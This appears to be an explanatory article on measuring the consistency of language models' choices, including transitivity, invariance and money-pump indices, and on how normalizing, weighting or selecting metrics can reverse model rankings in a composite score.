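# Ranking reversals when several coherence metrics are combined into one score

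## What coherence metrics measure and why they can disagree

A coherence metric measures how far an AI model's choices satisfy one requirement of consistency. Most of these requirements come from economics and decision theory, where they define when someone's choices can be described as pursuing one stable set of preferences. Researchers now apply them to large language models because people increasingly let these models choose on their behalf. In this literature, "preference" means a pattern in what a model picks and does not imply that the model feels anything. An evaluator who wants an overall verdict usually merges several metrics into a single composite score for each model, and the ranking of the models can depend on how the metrics are merged.

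In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve language models a long series of investment choices. Each option had an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model answered with a single letter. One of their metrics, transitivity, measures whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.000 on it and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Another metric, independence of irrelevant alternatives, measures whether the odds of choosing one investment over another stay the same when a third is added with a lower return and a higher risk than either. If the third investment shifts the odds by a factor of k, the score is 2/(1 + k), so a threefold shift gives 0.5. Haiku averaged 0.498 on this metric and GPT-4o averaged 0.301.

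A plain average of the two metrics gives Haiku 0.678 and GPT-4o 0.651, so Haiku leads. An evaluator who cares more about transitivity can give it more weight, and GPT-4o leads once that weight passes about 58%. This is a ranking reversal, in which two models change order because of a scoring choice while their measured behaviour stays the same. Buchanan and Foster write that transitivity scores start at 0.957, but their own table gives Haiku a lower score. If that score is a misprint for 0.957, the two metrics still rank the models in opposite orders, but GPT-4o leads only when transitivity has more than 82% of the weight.

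The ranking of some pairs of models cannot be reversed this way. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B ties with Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B on three of Buchanan and Foster's six metrics and beats it on the other three, including transitivity (0.994 to 0.983) and independence of irrelevant alternatives (0.824 to 0.322). Ministral therefore dominates Qwen, meaning it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Any weighted average with positive weights puts Ministral ahead. Setting some weights to zero can at most produce a tie, so Qwen can lead only if some weight is negative. Adding a seventh metric on which Qwen did better would end the dominance. GPT-4o and Haiku each lead on two metrics and tie on the other two, so neither dominates.

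The twelve models form the comparison set, the group that an evaluator ranks. Adding or removing a model can change the order of two others, because some methods score each model relative to the rest of the group.

### How researchers elicit preferences

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two short descriptions of a state of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer, with instructions to reply only "A" or "B". A single reply is weak evidence because the same model may answer differently when asked again or when the options are swapped. The researchers therefore asked in both orders, collected repeated answers and converted the counts into a probability that the model picks x over y. Their 500 outcomes make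 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask in full, so they used a procedure to select the pairs likely to be most informative.

Later studies varied this procedure. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, asked each question twenty times, ten in each order, and pooled the answers into one win rate. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used every pair among fifty items, in both orders and four wordings, with random labels instead of "A" and "B". A language model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, and where researchers can read those probabilities, they can get the choice probability directly, without repeating the question. Buchanan and Foster did this with the models whose internals are public and mostly used repeated sampling for the others.

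An answer to a hypothetical question also has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made twenty models begin the task they picked, such as alphabetizing forty words instead of eighty. The paper considers these choices closer to what economists call revealed preference.

Pooling trials across the two presentation orders discards information that the metrics need. Suppose a model picks A in ten of twenty trials, with A listed first in half of them. The model may be indifferent between the two options, its answers may be noise, or it may have picked the first option every time. The pooled win rate is 50% in all three cases, and position bias is visible only in the separate counts for each order.

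### The basic metrics

For transitivity, the simplest formula counts cycles. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, drew random subsets of K items and computed

share without a cycle = (subsets of K items whose answers contain no cycle) / (subsets drawn).

Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. report the probability that a random triple is cyclic, which is one minus the probability that a random subset of K = 3 items has no cycles. A good score depends on the subset size. Three items form three pairs, with eight possible answer patterns. Two of those patterns are cycles, so a model answering at random would pass 75% of the time. Five items form ten pairs, and only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns have no cycles, so the same model would pass about 12% of the time. Any longer cycle contains a cyclic triple when every pair has an answer, but if researchers skip some pairs, a cycle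 of four items can exist without one.

These counts treat an option as the winner of a pair even if it has only a bare majority. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show how much depends on that threshold. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, in twelve sets of questions per model. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking if each choice had to follow it at least half the time, but only 8 did if the threshold was nine times in ten. Chawla and colleagues use a different kind of strict condition. If a model picks A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Picking A over C 55% of the time would break this rule without creating a cycle.

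Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the model either prefers one or is indifferent. A pair where neither holds is a preferential gap. Gaps are hard to measure under forced choice because the instructions forbid the reply that would reveal one. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in, which is the average confidence with which a model picks a side. Buchanan and Foster instead measure the probability that the reply is one of the offered letters, which was 0.758 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and at least 0.9 for the other eleven models. The two measures can disagree. A model that always replied "A" or "B", with even odds on every pair, would score 1 on Buchanan and Foster's measure but have the lowest possible decisiveness, even though indifference is compatible with completeness. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases,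 or reply that the choice is random, so they fit a separate parameter for the share of answers that are effectively random.

Invariance requires the same choice when the order, wording or framing changes but the options do not. Liu and colleagues give two formulas:

order agreement = (pairs with the same winner in both orders) / (all pairs)

negation agreement = (questions whose answer flips when the question is negated) / (all questions).

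The second formula compares a model's answers to opposite questions, such as "which summary is more coherent?" and "which is less coherent?" A consistent model should name a different summary for each. Buchanan and Foster add a test with two identical portfolios, where each letter should get half the probability. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000 on it, so practically all the probability went to one position. Buchanan and Foster argue that this failure has no economic cost, since both letters stand for the same portfolio, and they find that an option's position affects choices only when the two options are nearly equal in value. A model can therefore fail the identical-options test completely and still choose the same option in either order for most pairs that differ clearly.

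Someone must also decide which changes should not affect the answer. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which deals with the probabilities that models state, recommends fixing a role for the model, such as weather forecaster, and testing consistency only within that role. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) also tests consistency across question formats that the people deploying the model have declared equivalent in meaning.

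For stability, the question stays exactly the same and the researcher asks it again. Liu and colleagues collected ten answers per question and computed

self-agreement = (answers that match the majority answer) / (all answers).

With two options, this score runs from 0.5 to 1. It depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's replies are. When temperature is near zero, the model gives its most likely answer almost every time, so a high score then reflects the setting as much as the model.

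Exploitability is how much a trader could extract from the model through exchanges it accepts. The classic case is the money pump, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up with the original item and less money. Economists measure this on purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) defines the index as the trader's total profit around a cycle divided by the shopper's total spending on it. For example, a shopper buys two apples and a pear for 5 when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, although one apple and two pears would have cost 4. The next day the prices swap, and the shopper buys one apple and two pears for 5, although the first basket would now have cost 4. Each day's choice wastes 1 of the 5 spent, so the index is 2/10, or 20%. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) interprets an index of 0.059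 as 5.9% of expenditure open to extraction. The formula needs prices and budgets, which a simple choice between two outcomes doesn't provide.

A parallel measure for stated probabilities uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) defines incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. If a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain 50%, a bettor who sells it both bets, each paying 1, collects 1.10 and pays out 1. The profit is 0.10 on a total stake of 2, or 0.05 per unit. If the measure did not divide by the total stake, the bettor could increase the profit without limit by raising the stakes, and every incoherent model would have an infinite score.

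### How the criteria fail separately

None of these requirements guarantees the rest. The table scores six invented models on three items, A, B and C. In the last row, every column except the first uses the majority answer.

| Invented model | Self-agreement | Order agreement | Same answer after rewording | Negation agreement | Triples without a cycle | Pairs answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
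| Always picks the option listed first | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Depends on the listing | 100% |
| Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ranks A, B, C in one wording and C, B, A in another | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% in each wording | 100% |
| Prefers A to B, declines any comparison with C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Names the better item even when asked for the worse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
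| Follows the ranking A, B, C in 60% of answers | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a model that always picks the first option, the number of cycles depends on how the researcher orders each pair. If the researcher lists every pair alphabetically, the model produces a perfectly consistent ranking with A on top. If the order is random for each pair, its answers are random too, and a quarter of its triples are cyclic. If the researcher asks in both orders and pools the answers, every pair is a tie and there are no cycles. Real models show a milder version of this. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and counted cycles in the raw answers, and they note that models with a strong position bias are more likely to show cycles. They keep those models in the count, reasoning that a cycle is incoherent whatever produced it. That is defensible when the metric is used alone, but a composite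 score that also includes order agreement would penalise a model twice for the same bias.

In practice, models often give rankings that are consistent within one order of presentation but change when the order is reversed. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 sets of moral trade-offs in both orders, and in 26 of them the ranking of moral principles, or the pattern of violations, changed with the order alone. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked a principle concerned with care as the worst to violate, but ranked it second from last when the options were swapped, and both rankings were transitive. In the same study, DeepSeek resembled the hypothetical 60% model, since its choices fitted a single ranking in nine of twelve sets at the one-half threshold and in none at nine-tenths.

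Pooling such rankings can make preferences look either less or more transitive than they are. Suppose three wordings yield the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each is transitive, but pooled they favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one, which is a cycle. Chawla and colleagues propose that many observed cycles arise in this way, from several consistent orderings inside one model. Differences in wording cannot be the full explanation, because they still found significant violations of their strict condition after fixing both the wording and the order. Wasson and colleagues found the opposite effect. When they averaged over all twelve sets, four of the five models satisfied a single transitive ranking, but for three of those four, it matched none of the rankings the model had produced in any individual set.

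Exploitability doesn't always match the other criteria either. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept money pumps as an argument against cycles but deny that they show preferences must be complete. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never accepting an offer it likes less than one it turned down earlier. The model in the table that declines comparisons with C could be entirely safe from exploitation if it followed this policy. A model without cycles can still be exploited if its answers change with how the options are presented. A trader could charge the model that picks the first option a small fee for each swap, indefinitely, by always naming the swap first.

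Dragonevskiy measured coherence in small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their stated probabilities were nearly coherent within one question format, but bets that exploited inconsistencies between formats, or between a statement and its negation, earned guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training against such bets reduced these profits to nearly zero, and the largest trained model was also almost fully confident on most questions. A forecaster who puts 100% on one answer and 0% on its negation gives a bettor no guaranteed profit, however often the answer is wrong.

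In real data the metrics are loosely related. Liu and colleagues found that transitivity rises with self-agreement on all three of their tasks, but they warn that a model that is strong on one metric is not necessarily strong on the others. When ten models compared text summaries, Mistral-7B, one of the older models, ranked second on transitivity, seventh on order agreement and ninth on negation. Buchanan and Foster describe a strong link between their identical-options test and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the correlation across the twelve models in their table is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on the identical-options test and 0.802 on independence.

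### From several metrics to one score

People want a single coherence score for several purposes. Wang and colleagues wanted to test the disputed claim that coherence is correlated with capability, so they needed one coherence score per model to plot against a capability index. Ajayi and colleagues hope to use their measurements as a reward signal for training more coherent agents, which requires a quantity to maximize. Buchanan and Foster offer their tests as a protocol for checking agents that will handle other people's money. Someone choosing one of twelve models for a job, with six scores for each, has to weigh the metrics against each other, explicitly or implicitly, if no model is best on every metric.

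An evaluator building the score must choose which metrics to include, what scale to put them on, how much weight to give each, and what rule to use to combine them. GPT-4o and Haiku are close enough for all four choices to matter. If the evaluator replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with Buchanan and Foster's completeness measure, GPT-4o leads on both transitivity and completeness (0.998 to 0.970 on completeness), so the two metrics no longer disagree. The scale determines how large a gap looks. Haiku trails by 0.143 on transitivity, which is the entire spread among the twelve models, while its lead of 0.197 on independence of irrelevant alternatives covers about a quarter of the spread there. In a weighted average of the raw scores on these two metrics, GPT-4o leads only if transitivity gets more than about 58% of the weight. Across all six metrics, counting wins gives a tie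 at two each, while averaging the scores gives Haiku a narrow lead.

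## Choosing the metrics and deciding what counts as a better value

Two models can swap ranks before an evaluator averages any scores, because researchers can usually score the same requirement in more than one way. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether improving an option ever makes a model choose it less often. They scored the same answers in several ways, and the model that ranked last on their main score ranked second on two others.

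### The ladder experiment

The researchers turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into "value ladders". A ladder is seven versions of one statement, ordered from least to most desirable, with the original at step 4. Only one property changes from step to step, and it changes in quality, not in number. Their instructions give a generator that goes from poor to excellent as a good example, and one generator becoming five as a bad one. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers picked out 35 for rewriting.

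OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders in three ways, and 100 passed all three checks. It had to prefer the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons (123 ladders passed) and put the seven shuffled steps in exactly the right order (109 passed). It also looked for signs that a step changed something besides the intended property. This last check was lenient, since only 9 of the 124 ladders that passed did so outright, and the other 115 were kept because the evidence was inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart, in which case a small drop between them is weak evidence about coherence.

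Next, the researchers compared every ladder step with 30 fixed comparison statements from other categories. The model chose between each pair 20 times at temperature zero, 10 times in each order, and the win rate is the share of those choices in which it picked the ladder statement. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model produces 3,000 curves from about 420,000 answers.

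Six of the 16 configurations were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in three sizes, each with reasoning on and off. The other ten came from Anthropic, Nvidia (Nemotron), Z.AI (GLM), Mistral and Meta. One of these, GLM-4.5 Base, has had its initial training on text but no training as an assistant.

### Three scores for the same curves

Strict monotonicity is the main score:

strict monotonicity = (curves in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next) / (all curves).

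A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90 fails because it drops from 0.50 to 0.45, a difference of one answer out of twenty.

Isotonic R² measures how large such drops are. The researcher finds the never-falling curve that lies closest to the observed one and computes

R² = 1 − (squared distance from the observed curve to the closest never-falling curve) / (squared distance from the observed curve to its own average).

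In the example, the closest curve that never falls replaces both 0.50 and 0.45 with their average, 0.475, and R² is 0.997. Ajayi and colleagues also fit a curve that never rises and keep the higher R².

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test looks for a rising trend in the individual answers. For every pair of steps, it compares each of the 20 answers at the lower step with each of the 20 at the higher step. A comparison counts as 1 if the model picked the ladder statement only at the higher step, 0 if only at the lower step, and a half if both answers were the same. The researcher adds up the counts and checks whether a total that high would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The reported score is the share of curves that pass this test, as the example curve easily does.

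The table gives the published results. The last column comes from direct comparisons between steps of the same ladder.

| Configuration | Strict monotonicity (%) | Significant rising trend (%) | Isotonic R² | Higher step preferred in direct comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1 | 58.0 | 0.955 | 98.2 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning off | 79.5 | 79.1 | 0.957 | 98.6 |
| Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 76.0 | 63.5 | 0.930 | 98.8 |
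| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 74.3 | 70.0 | 0.962 | 99.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Super, reasoning on | 74.0 | 74.3 | 0.958 | 94.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Super, reasoning off | 71.9 | 89.6 | 0.965 | 97.7 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning on | 70.7 | 75.8 | 0.955 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reasoning off | 60.0 | 81.5 | 0.893 | 95.9 |
| Mistral Small 2603, reasoning on | 59.8 | 84.0 | 0.949 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 58.6 | 66.3 | 0.914 | 99.4 |
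| Ministral 3B, reasoning off | 58.2 | 83.6 | 0.916 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning on | 58.2 | 76.8 | 0.928 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning off | 54.1 | 82.3 | 0.932 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 41.3 | 77.2 | 0.880 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3 | 86.1 | 0.853 | 95.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Base, reasoning off | 10.1 | 87.4 | 0.964 | not reported |
| Average | 59.5 | 77.2 | 0.932 | 97.3 |

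Models nearly always prefer the higher step when they compare two steps directly. A drop in a curve therefore conflicts with the model's own choices, so the researchers do not need to assume that their own ordering is right. GPT-5.4 without reasoning preferred the higher step 99.0% of the time, yet 58.7% of its curves contain a drop.

GLM-4.5 Base comes last on strict monotonicity and second on both isotonic R² and the trend test. Nine in ten of its curves drop somewhere, but a curve without drops fits them almost perfectly on average, so most of the drops must be small. Its last place may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. The other 15 configurations gave written answers at temperature zero, where repeated answers rarely differ, so their win rates cluster at a few values and neighbouring steps often tie, which strict monotonicity allows. For the base model, the researchers used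 the probabilities it assigns to each answer. If those went into the curves unrounded, exact ties would be rare and even the slightest drop would make a curve fail.

An appendix to the paper instead attributes the base model's result to a strong trend in the wrong direction. Isotonic R² can't rule this out because it uses the better of the rising and falling fits. But the trend test counts only rising trends, and it detected one in 87.4% of the base model's curves.

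### Why flat curves pass

Opus 4.6 with reasoning shows the opposite pattern. It comes first on strict monotonicity and last on the trend test, and its average win rate hardly changes from step 1 to step 7. A perfectly flat curve passes strict monotonicity because it never falls, but fails the trend test because the answers at higher steps are no more favourable than those at lower steps. Isotonic R² is undefined for a flat curve, since both distances in the formula are zero, so someone has to decide whether to count it as 1 or 0, or leave it out.

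The two percentages for Opus imply a minimum for how often this happened. Since 80.1% of its curves never fall and only 58.0% have a significant trend, at least 22.1% never fall and have no significant trend. With 20 answers per step, such curves must be flat or very nearly flat. The same subtraction gives at least 12.5% for Opus without reasoning, 4.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning and 0.4% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning. It gives no minimum for the other configurations.

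A flat curve can be coherent. Someone who would always rather save a life than own a generator will choose the life however good the generator gets. Other figures in the paper suggest that many of Opus's choices are like this. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the rest from the step number and the comparison statement. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect separation of the two choices. Opus with reasoning had the highest AUC, 0.961. When they shuffled the step numbers, so that only the comparison statement was informative, the average AUC across all configurations was 0.664. Opus's was still 0.757, so its choice depends largely on what it is comparing the ladder with.

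So a flat curve doesn't show incoherence, but it is also little evidence of coherence, because the model faced no decision that could have exposed a contradiction. An evaluator could reasonably exclude such curves. If the share of flat curves for each model were exactly the minimum given above, strict monotonicity on the remaining curves would be 74.5% for Opus with reasoning and 79.4% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning, and Opus would lose first place. The true shares could be higher for either model, so this shows only that the order at the top depends on how the evaluator treats flat curves.

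The prediction test also contains a reversal. Opus with reasoning had the highest AUC but the smallest share of ladders on which the step number significantly improved the predictions (85%). The base model had the lowest AUC (0.794) and the largest share of such ladders (99%).

Ajayi and colleagues use isotonic R² to check whether strict monotonicity rejects curves because of small local drops, and the trend test to check that models respond to the steps at all. They do not rank models by either. A composite score that weighted all three equally would combine metrics that can favor different models. Across the 16 configurations, the rank correlation between strict monotonicity and the trend test is about −0.58, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (opposite orders). For all three sizes of GPT-5.4, turning reasoning on raised strict monotonicity by 17 to 33 points and lowered the share of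 significant trends by 9 to 12 points.

A different mix of topics would also change the models' percentages and could change their order. Of the 100 ladders, 29 concern US politics and only one concerns religion. With reasoning off, average strict monotonicity ranged from 38% on personal freedom to 68% on life and species, and the lowest-scoring topics were not the same for every model.

### Counting violations and costing them

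Economists face the same problem when they measure how consistently people shop. If a shopper buys one basket when another was cheaper, they reveal that they prefer the basket they bought. The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles of such preferences. It relies on the assumption that people prefer more to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without this assumption, a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could have made any set of purchases. A shopper can only pass or fail the axiom, and one mistake is enough to fail, so economists have developed indices of how badly a shopper fails.

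The previous section described a shopper who spent 5 on each of two days, when the other day's basket would have cost 4. Four common indices score this shopper as follows.

- The critical cost efficiency index shrinks the shopper's budgets until the cycles disappear. A purchase then reveals a preference only over baskets that fit within a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest e that leaves no cycle. Here it is 0.8.
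- The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another. The economist has to drop one of the two purchases here, so it is 50%.
- The money pump index, the trader's profit as a share of spending, is again 20%. With several cycles, economists usually report the mean or the median.
- The minimum cost index is the cheapest way to break every cycle by disregarding revealed preferences, as a share of total spending. Each preference costs as much as the shopper would have saved by buying the other basket. Disregarding one preference costs 1 out of 10, so the index is 10%.

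Higher values are better on the first two indices and worse on the other two.

Three hypothetical shoppers each make ten purchases of 100, arranged in five pairs. Each pair involves different goods, which are unaffordable on the other days, so cycles can only form within a pair. The first shopper has a cycle in every pair but would have saved only 1 each time by buying the other basket. The second also has five cycles but would have saved 20 each time. The third has one cycle and would have saved 40 on each of its two purchases.

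| Invented shopper | Houtman–Maks | Critical cost efficiency | Mean money pump | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cycles, saving of 1 | 50% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Five cycles, saving of 20 | 50% | 0.80 | 20% | 10% |
| One cycle, saving of 40 | 90% | 0.60 | 40% | 4% |

The Houtman–Maks index counts inconsistent purchases, so it ranks the shopper with one large cycle first. Critical cost efficiency and the mean money pump rank the same shopper last because they reflect how costly a cycle is, not how many there are. The minimum cost index ranks that shopper between the other two. Dean and Martin introduced this index in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (2016) so that both the number and the severity of violations would count.

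Strict monotonicity counts the curves that drop, and isotonic R² reflects how far they drop. GLM-4.5 Base has many curves that drop, but only slightly.

Two indices that measure cost can also give opposite rankings. Critical cost efficiency breaks each cycle at its weakest link, while the money pump index adds up all the links. If the alternatives in a cycle of two purchases of 100 would have cost 99 and 50, critical cost efficiency is 0.99 and the money pump is 25.5%. If both alternatives would have cost 90, critical cost efficiency falls to 0.90, which is worse, but the money pump falls to 10%, which is better. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) constructs an extreme case with three purchases, in which critical cost efficiency is a perfect 1 and the money pump can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

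Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives a case closer to what researchers find in language models. Two shoppers, Alice and Bob, each have the same two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, and Bob switches every period. Most people would call Alice more consistent, but critical cost efficiency is 0.8 for both. The money pump on any pair of their conflicting purchases is also 30% for both. The Houtman–Maks index gives Alice 90% and Bob 50%, because Alice becomes consistent after removing one purchase and Bob only after removing five.

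*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) proves that no index of this kind can be both accurate and continuous for ordinary preferences. Roughly, an accurate index gives a perfect score only when the choices are consistent, and a continuous index never jumps after a tiny change. According to the same paper, the Houtman–Maks and money pump indices are accurate but can jump, while critical cost efficiency can give a perfect score to a shopper who breaks the axiom when the two baskets in one of the comparisons cost exactly the same. *Revealed Rationality* offers a way to avoid such ties in tests of AI models, where the researcher sets the prices. If the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model spends its whole budget, exact ties have zero probability.

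The type of data also limits which metrics can be used. Critical cost efficiency, minimum cost and the money pump all require prices. Houtman–Maks requires only choices, so it also works when a model picks between two described outcomes.

### How far the indices agree in real data

The indices agree more closely on real shoppers, who seldom resemble these constructed cases. In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) compared several indices on two years of grocery purchases by 977 Denver households and found no rank correlation below 0.80. The lowest was between critical cost efficiency and Houtman–Maks. An early version of the minimum cost index had correlations of 0.91 with critical cost efficiency and 0.84 with Houtman–Maks, which fits its design as a compromise between measuring cost and counting observations.

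Echenique and colleagues found that the money pump index and critical cost efficiency agreed less on longer cycles in the purchases of 494 households. The correlation between them was 0.78 for cycles of two purchases, 0.63 for three and 0.52 for four. Longer cycles have more links for the index to add up, while critical cost efficiency still depends on the weakest link.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* has the most detailed comparison, using investment-experiment choices and supermarket purchases from the same 1,055 people. The rank correlations between the four indices averaged 0.809 across the two settings. They ranged from 0.582, between Houtman–Maks and the money pump in the supermarket, to 0.988, between critical cost efficiency and minimum cost in the experiment.

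Correlations like these allow many reversals. If both scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.81 means that the two indices rank about one in five pairs of people in opposite orders. The proportion is about three in ten at 0.58 and one in twenty even at 0.99. An average trend across a thousand people can remain detectable despite these reversals, but a ranking of a dozen models may be unreliable because readers care about each position.

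The same study found that the setting mattered far more than the index. People who were consistent in the experiment were no more likely than others to be consistent in the supermarket, whichever index the researchers used. The unit of measurement can also matter. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, report that correlations between rationality and traits such as education or income can change sign when the researcher measures violations in dollars instead of percentages, though less so in experimental data.

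### What to check before a metric goes into the score

An evaluator can catch many of these problems by calculating a metric's value for a few artificial choosers whose behaviour is obvious. The table shows these values for the three scores that Ajayi and colleagues used. The coin-flip figures are approximate.

| Artificial chooser | Strict monotonicity | Isotonic R² | Significant rising trend |
|---|---|---|---|
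| Flips a coin for every answer | 0.2% | Below 0.55 | 5% |
| Always picks the comparison statement | 100% | Undefined | 0% |
| Always picks the option listed first | 100% | Undefined | 0% |
| Picks the ladder statement less often at each higher step | 0% | Up to 1 | 0% |
| Switches once to the ladder statement and stays with it | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Strict monotonicity easily separates real models from coin flips, since even the base model scores 10.1%, far above the 0.2% for coin flips. But a model that always picked the first option would also get a perfect score, because its curves would be flat at 0.5, with ten wins in twenty trials at every step. Strict monotonicity should therefore enter a composite score only with a safeguard against flat curves, such as excluding them or reporting their number separately.

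The coin-flip row also depends on what is random. At temperature zero, a model with no preference might give an arbitrary answer to each question and repeat it ten times. Such a model would pass strict monotonicity about 3% of the time. It would pass the trend test about a third of the time instead of 5%, because the test treats ten copies of one answer as ten independent answers.

A poor baseline can be misleading, as the shopping studies show. Dean and Martin found that their households could be made consistent at a cost of only 0.16% of spending, but simulated shoppers who chose at random needed only 0.45%, so a low figure alone is weak evidence of consistency. When the researchers divided the same purchases into 38 product categories instead of three, real households needed 0.18% and random ones 0.01%. Real households seemed less rational than random ones because the random shoppers spread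 their money over all 38 categories, which rarely produces cycles, while real households bought from about eight categories a month. When the simulation instead drew its baskets from the way households actually divided their spending, the real households again scored as more consistent than the simulated ones.

For a language model, the equivalent is a random chooser with the model's known tendencies, such as how often it picks the first option. Shuffling the labels on the model's real answers has a similar effect, and Ajayi and colleagues did this in their prediction test.

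A baseline also shows whether the questions were hard enough. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2023 test in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and averaged more than 0.997 on critical cost efficiency. The test could detect random choice, but two goods and a limited number of budgets leave few chances for inconsistent choices. If no option appears in more than one question, every possible set of answers is consistent. In the experiment with 1,055 people, by contrast, only 1.5% of random choosers scored above 0.9 on critical cost efficiency, and the real participants averaged 0.941.

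Before looking at the results, the evaluator should also state whether a higher or lower value of each metric is better, and why. For strict monotonicity, higher is better by definition. For the two-way form of isotonic R², higher is not always better, since a model that liked every option less as the option improved could score a perfect 1. Fitting only the rising curve would fix that. For the trend test, neither direction is clearly better, because a low share of significant trends may mean that a model ignores the steps or that it has firm priorities the steps do not affect. The test works better as a condition that a model has to meet, such as a minimum share of curves with a trend, than as a number to add to a total. Decisiveness, the stand-in for completeness, also has no clearly better direction, since a low value may only mean that the model is indifferent.

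The last check is for duplicate metrics, which would unintentionally give one requirement extra weight. Some duplicates are clear from the definitions. The share of triples with a cycle and the share without one contain the same information, and the appendix by Ajayi and colleagues lists two standard rank correlations, Kendall's and Spearman's, that both measure how closely win rates follow the order of the steps. Other duplicates appear only in the data, such as critical cost efficiency and minimum cost, which have a correlation of 0.988.

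However, a high correlation between two metrics is not enough reason to omit one, because the correlation depends on which configurations are compared. Strict monotonicity and isotonic R² have a rank correlation of about 0.72 across the 15 configurations other than GLM-4.5 Base, but about 0.45 when the base model is included. The two metrics respond differently to many small drops, and the base model is the only configuration with a great many of them.

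## Putting the metrics on a common scale

Normalization, which rescales metrics so that an evaluator can combine them, can reverse a ranking even when the stated weights stay the same. In Buchanan and Foster's data, a plain average of transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives put Claude 4.5 Haiku ahead of GPT-4o, 0.678 to 0.651. If the evaluator first rescales each metric so that the lowest of the twelve models gets 0 and the highest gets 1, GPT-4o comes out ahead. It has the highest transitivity and Haiku the lowest, so it leads by a full point on that metric, while Haiku leads by only about a quarter of a point on the other. GPT-4o would still be ahead if Haiku's transitivity were 0.957 instead of 0.857, because Haiku would still be lowest and rescaling would turn a gap of 0.043 into a full point.

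### The formulas

The table gives six common scales. The last column applies each scale to the strict monotonicity score of Opus 4.6 with reasoning. That score, 80.1%, was the highest among the 16 configurations that Ajayi and colleagues tested.

| Scale | Formula for a raw score x | Opus 4.6, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | x | 80.1 |
| Min–max | (x − lowest in the set) / (highest in the set − lowest in the set) | 1.00 |
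| Z-score | (x − average of the set) / (standard deviation of the set) | 1.08 |
| Rank | position of x in the sorted set | 1 |
| Fixed anchors | (x − lower anchor) / (upper anchor − lower anchor) | 0.80, with a random chooser at 0 and perfect consistency at 1 |
| Logarithm of the violation rate | −log₁₀(1 − x), with x as a fraction | 0.70 |

If a lower value of a metric is better, the evaluator has to flip it first, for example by changing its sign.

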